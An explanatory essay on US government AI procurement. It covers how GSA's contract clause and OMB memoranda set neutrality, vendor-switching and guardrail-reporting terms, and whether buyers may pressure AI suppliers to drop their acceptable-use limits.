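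The main objection is that this power can set policy without a vote in Congress. The neutrality requirement began as a presidential order, became an OMB memorandum and then entered GSA's clause. GSA's rules for class deviations allow it to add language that an executive order or OMB memorandum requires (GSA, 2026). Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) noted that GSA issued the March draft through an update to standing contracts rather than ordinary rulemaking, with very little time to comment.

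GSA later addressed part of this criticism. It published the June draft in the Federal Register, received more than 75 comments and accepted many of them. But much of that feedback came from companies that sell to the government. The clause also affects people with less reason to follow procurement news, such as those who receive benefits letters that an agency drafts with an AI assistant.

Contract terms set by memorandum can disappear as easily as they were made. President Biden's memorandum on using AI lasted barely a year before M-25-21 replaced it. His memorandum on buying AI had applied to new solicitations for less than two weeks when M-25-22 replaced it. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) calls such documents "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into structures and procedures that agencies can act on. When those procedures are replaced, an agency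 that has just trained its staff in them loses some of that work.

The replacement changed less than it might appear to. In Biden's purchasing memorandum, OMB had already told agencies to prevent dependence on one supplier and to make systems work together. Those terms remained after the presidency changed parties, and the neutrality requirement was added. Congress could make the shared terms permanent. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) pointed out that her bipartisan bill on defence contracts for AI overlapped with the White House's guidance on data and competition.

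Pressure on suppliers' safety limits is the most serious concern. Under M-26-04, agencies ask each supplier for its acceptable use policy, which implies that suppliers may have limits. The Pentagon then tried to exclude Anthropic from government work over two such limits. GSA's first draft would have overridden suppliers' limits through a general licence, and GSA abandoned it only after companies objected. If every large buyer insisted on being allowed all lawful uses, a supplier would have to drop its restrictions or lose their business.

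Refusing to buy a company's product respects the principle, which the Pentagon cited in defending the government's position, that elected officials should decide how the state uses its tools. It also leaves the company free to keep its limits for everyone else, whereas punishing the company discourages other suppliers from having such limits at all.

GSA's final clause can also support safety. Suppliers have seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's guardrails, and the government may test for safety as well as bias. An agency that used these powers well would learn about problems that ordinary customers might never hear of. As described in published accounts, the clause does not require the agency to tell them.

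Purchasing terms are easiest to defend when the government uses them much as any careful customer would, to protect interests such as its data, its records and its ability to switch vendors. They are harder to defend when they address questions that affect everyone, such as what counts as ideological content or whether a company may refuse to let its model guide weapons. A contract can settle these questions for one purchase, but other buyers and the public have had no say in it.
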